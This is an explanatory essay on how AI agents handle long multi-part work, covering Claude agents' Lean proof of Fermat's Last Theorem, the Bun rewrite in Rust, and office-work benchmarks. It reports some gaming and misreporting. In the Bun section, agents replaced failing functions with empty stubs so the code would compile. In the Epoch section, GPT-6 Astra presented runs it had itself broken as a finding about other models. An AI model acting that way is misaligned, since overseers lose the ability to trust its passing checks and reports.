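In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check. The proof rests on 29,511 theorems, so the job had far more parts than almost any benchmark task. Yet models of similar strength still fail at ordinary office work with far fewer parts.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising such a proof means rewriting it in a language like Lean, whose software accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones.

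Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that several early attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that keeps a shared graph of theorem statements. Its builders, DAPLab (2026), describe the graph as the platform's key idea. A further document, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, shows how the work proceeded:

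1. An agent posts a "card", which holds one theorem statement, and links it to the statements that its proof will rely on.
2. Other agents usually check that the statement is true as written.
3. An agent writes a proof that takes the linked statements for granted, and Lean checks it.
4. Once all the statements beneath a theorem have proofs too, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

An agent could therefore look up what was finished and what to try next without keeping the project's history in its context window. Each statement also had a plain-language description, so agents could search for results to reuse. Anthropic credits the graph in particular with reducing the effects of memory degradation.

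The failed attempts are the closest thing to a comparison run without the record, but they differed from the successful run in other ways too. Prove2Me also made Lean run faster and added the search function, and the team introduced a new harness at the same time. The successful run also reused some of the earlier work, which makes up about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate. The graph probably helped a good deal, but nobody knows how much of the difference was due to it.

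### Which entries in the graph were reliable

Agents could mark a card as proved only after Lean accepted the proof. This kept write errors out of the most important entry in the record. If the agents had judged the proofs themselves and been right 99.9% of the time, the chance that all 29,511 entries were correct would have been about one in seven trillion. When Lean rejected a proof, the agents had to make another attempt, but the bad proof did not enter the record.

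Other entries had weaker protection. Lean will not accept a proof of a false statement, but it will accept a proof of a larger theorem that assumes the false statement. Agents could therefore waste days building on a card that nobody could finish. They caught several false statements early by reviewing each other's work, though not always on the first review. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that one case was fine. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample before anyone had built on the lemma.

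Estimates of difficulty were the least reliable entries. On the morning of day 5, the shared plan listed the rest of one major theorem as one to three weeks of work, and the agents finished it that evening. Another step, estimated at "weeks", took them a little over two hours. An estimate could also be too low, as when an agent found that a lemma estimated at days needed a result estimated at months. A wrong estimate can lead agents to choose the wrong task, but it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

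Cards marked "proved" still needed a further check, because the platform tested each card separately. The team recompiled all the theorems outside the platform, built them as a single project and ran two independent checking tools. On the night the last card closed, a person in the team's chat had asked whether the theorem was now fully formalised, and an agent had replied that it was proved on the platform, pending the recheck.

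Even with the graph, agents repeated one another's work inside the proofs. In its own review of the result, which Anthropic published, Claude found that about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Claude attributes this to agents proving each card in isolation, which also kept their contexts small. The duplication made the proof a lot of work to maintain. After an update of Lean and its main library, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair.

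People wrote no mathematics during the run except the one-line statement of the goal, and only occasionally suggested priorities. But the agents could follow a published proof, so they did not have to work out the overall argument themselves. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a grant to formalise the same theorem, considers the result very informative about formalisation but uninformative about mathematics itself, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

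The approach also works on a smaller budget. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me to have agents formalise Vinogradov's theorem on sums of three primes in three days. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 redid the Fermat proof in 30 hours in November. Because that run used a different model, its shorter time doesn't show whether the record helped.

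### Rewriting Bun

Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used Claude agents to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Up to 64 agents worked at once. Sumner spent most of those days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when something went wrong, so the run was not unattended.

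Sumner prepared two shared records before the translation began. The first was a guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust patterns, which Claude wrote after about three hours of discussion with him. The second was a table of how long each field in Bun's data structures has to stay in memory. Zig leaves this to the programmer, whereas Rust requires it to be stated in the code. For fields that were hard to express in Rust, one agent proposed an entry and two others checked it for mistakes. Sumner then tried the whole procedure on three files before running it on all 1,448.

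For each piece of code, one agent wrote the translation, two reviewed it and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they found code that compiled without errors but would have released the same memory twice. Reviewers who read the writer's whole history might have repeated the writer's mistakes, as probably happened when Sinha and colleagues had several copies of a model vote on the same long transcript.

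In later stages, ordinary code generated the agents' to-do lists. The compiler produced about 16,000 errors, which a program saved to files and divided among the agents. The agents then worked from failed tests in Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million separate checks. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Ordinary code can also write much of the ledger for a machine-generated log.

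The agents' mistakes show what such checks can miss:

- Within two minutes of the start of the full translation, agents began to undo one another's changes, because they shared the same files and used commands that affected all of them. Sumner banned the commands.
- When he asked the agents to get the code to compile, some replaced the functions that had errors with empty ones. The compiler accepted these, although the work was not done. Sumner told the reviewers to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours.
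- At least 19 faults got past the compiler, the reviewers and the tests, and the team has since fixed them. One was a limit that an agent had set to a temporary value, with a comment to replace it in a later phase. The value stayed, and it cut the number of long filenames that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects.

The last of these was a failure to use a record. The comment was accurate and easy to find, but no later step checked for unfinished items. Keeping a list of open tasks and requiring it to be empty before the merge would probably have caught it.

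Sumner says the rewritten program fixes 128 bugs from the previous version and has run inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, since June. Willison (2026) confirmed that Claude Code includes the unreleased rewrite by finding its version number in his own copy. The agents' work cost about $165,000 at public prices, and Sumner estimates that it would have taken three engineers a year.

### Why these successes are hard to generalise

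Companies choose which runs to publish. Anthropic mentions its failed attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem in an account of the one that worked, and other projects may have failed without being published. Both runs used Anthropic's models, and Sumner works for the company. The proof and the program are real, but we can't infer a success rate for projects of this size from them.

Neither project includes a second run with the same model, tools and checks but no shared record. Such a run might well have failed, since no context window could hold 13 million lines of Lean. But the agents could have reconstructed much of the project's state by searching the finished files, a form of raw retrieval. Nobody has tested whether that would have been enough.

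Both projects also had unusually strong checks. Suppose a job has 100 parts, and an agent gets each part right on 80% of attempts and tries again whenever a check finds an error.

| Errors that the check catches | Chance that all 100 parts are right |
| --- | --- |
| None | practically 0% |
| Half | practically 0% |
| 95% | 29% |
| All | 100% |

With a perfect check, a job that would otherwise almost certainly fail takes 125 attempts on average. If the check misses one error in 20, the job is still more likely to fail than succeed. Lean is a perfect check of whether a proof is valid, so it belongs in the last row. Bun's compiler and tests caught enough errors for people to repair the rest. Most work has no check this reliable, so a record of finished parts will include some with undetected errors.

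### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested whether models can do its employees' jobs. In a first trial in February 2026, described in its *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher picked three tasks, favouring his own work, and the models failed all three.

The group then built a larger test, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. In October, the group gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics and writing short research reports to building interactive data tools and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no help.

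In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the agents' work against the standards for human work. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Even so, if an employee had handed in the same work, it would have been rejected or sent back for revision on every task. Someone has to find the errors in a mostly correct report, which can take much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

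The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needs judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style. Neither agent had lost information. A ledger would have listed the failed runs correctly, but GPT-6 Astra could still have misinterpreted them. These are only two examples, so lost information may explain some of the other failures.

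Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees. The two models named in the title lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. There has been some progress. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, after Claude Fable 5.1 began to get it right on most first attempts, and employees now partly automate that step.

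### Other tests of whole jobs

Scores are lower still when a job counts only if all of it is good enough. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the test first appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.8. The newer agents also had better harnesses, so the models do not account for the whole gain.

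On a set of 91 office tasks, Claude Fable 5 came first but fully solved only 3%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. A structured record might help with such errors by bringing related facts together before anyone asks for them, but only if the agent recognised the details as important when it wrote the record.

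Agents also score lower on harder tasks, but not always because the tasks are longer. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports a pass rate of 26.2% overall on a test called Agents' Last Exam, and an average of 2.6% on the hardest tasks. PYMNTS blames long, multi-step work, though the hardest tasks may also need more skill at each step. Results from the strategy game Slay the Spire separate the effects of length and difficulty a little better. According to Mantell and Stewart, GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty and 17% at the highest. The game is not much longer at the highest setting, but it punishes mistakes more severely. An agent that can keep going for a whole game may therefore still lose most of its runs at that setting.

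### A simulated shop

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) examined what goes wrong in very long runs. An agent manages a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task is simple, but a full run takes more than 20 million tokens. The best models of early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed. Some agents forgot orders, and some misread a delivery date and acted as if the goods had already arrived. Others got into loops of increasingly strange behaviour from which they rarely recovered.

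Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up. The agents also broke down despite having a notepad, a table of stored values and a searchable database. A full window was therefore probably not the main cause. The loops look more like the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured, in which a model's earlier errors make new ones more likely. A correct stock table helps only if the agent checks it before deciding that a delivery has arrived.

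Current models can run for longer. ORGWorld, a newer test, simulates nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities change and agents have to follow a company's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of these days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Thirteen of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. If days were independent, even the leading model, at 69.6% per day, would complete all five days of a work week only about 16% of the time.

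Agents also may not get better at a job by repeating it. In another Epoch AI test, models played a complex board game repeatedly, and *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence that they learned from experience.

### Agents that companies have deployed

Companies mostly avoid such long runs. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) surveyed 306 people who build or run agents and studied 20 deployments in detail. It found that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person has to intervene. Reliability stays high in such short runs because errors have little chance to compound. Structured memory can also add little within a single run, since ten steps usually fit easily into the context window.

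The survey predates the strongest models of 2026, and typical runs have probably become longer since. Longer runs will need more checking, and 74% of the agents in the survey depended mainly on people to evaluate their work. A company that lets an agent take 100 steps instead of ten gives its reviewer ten times as much to read at once, unless software checks part of it first.
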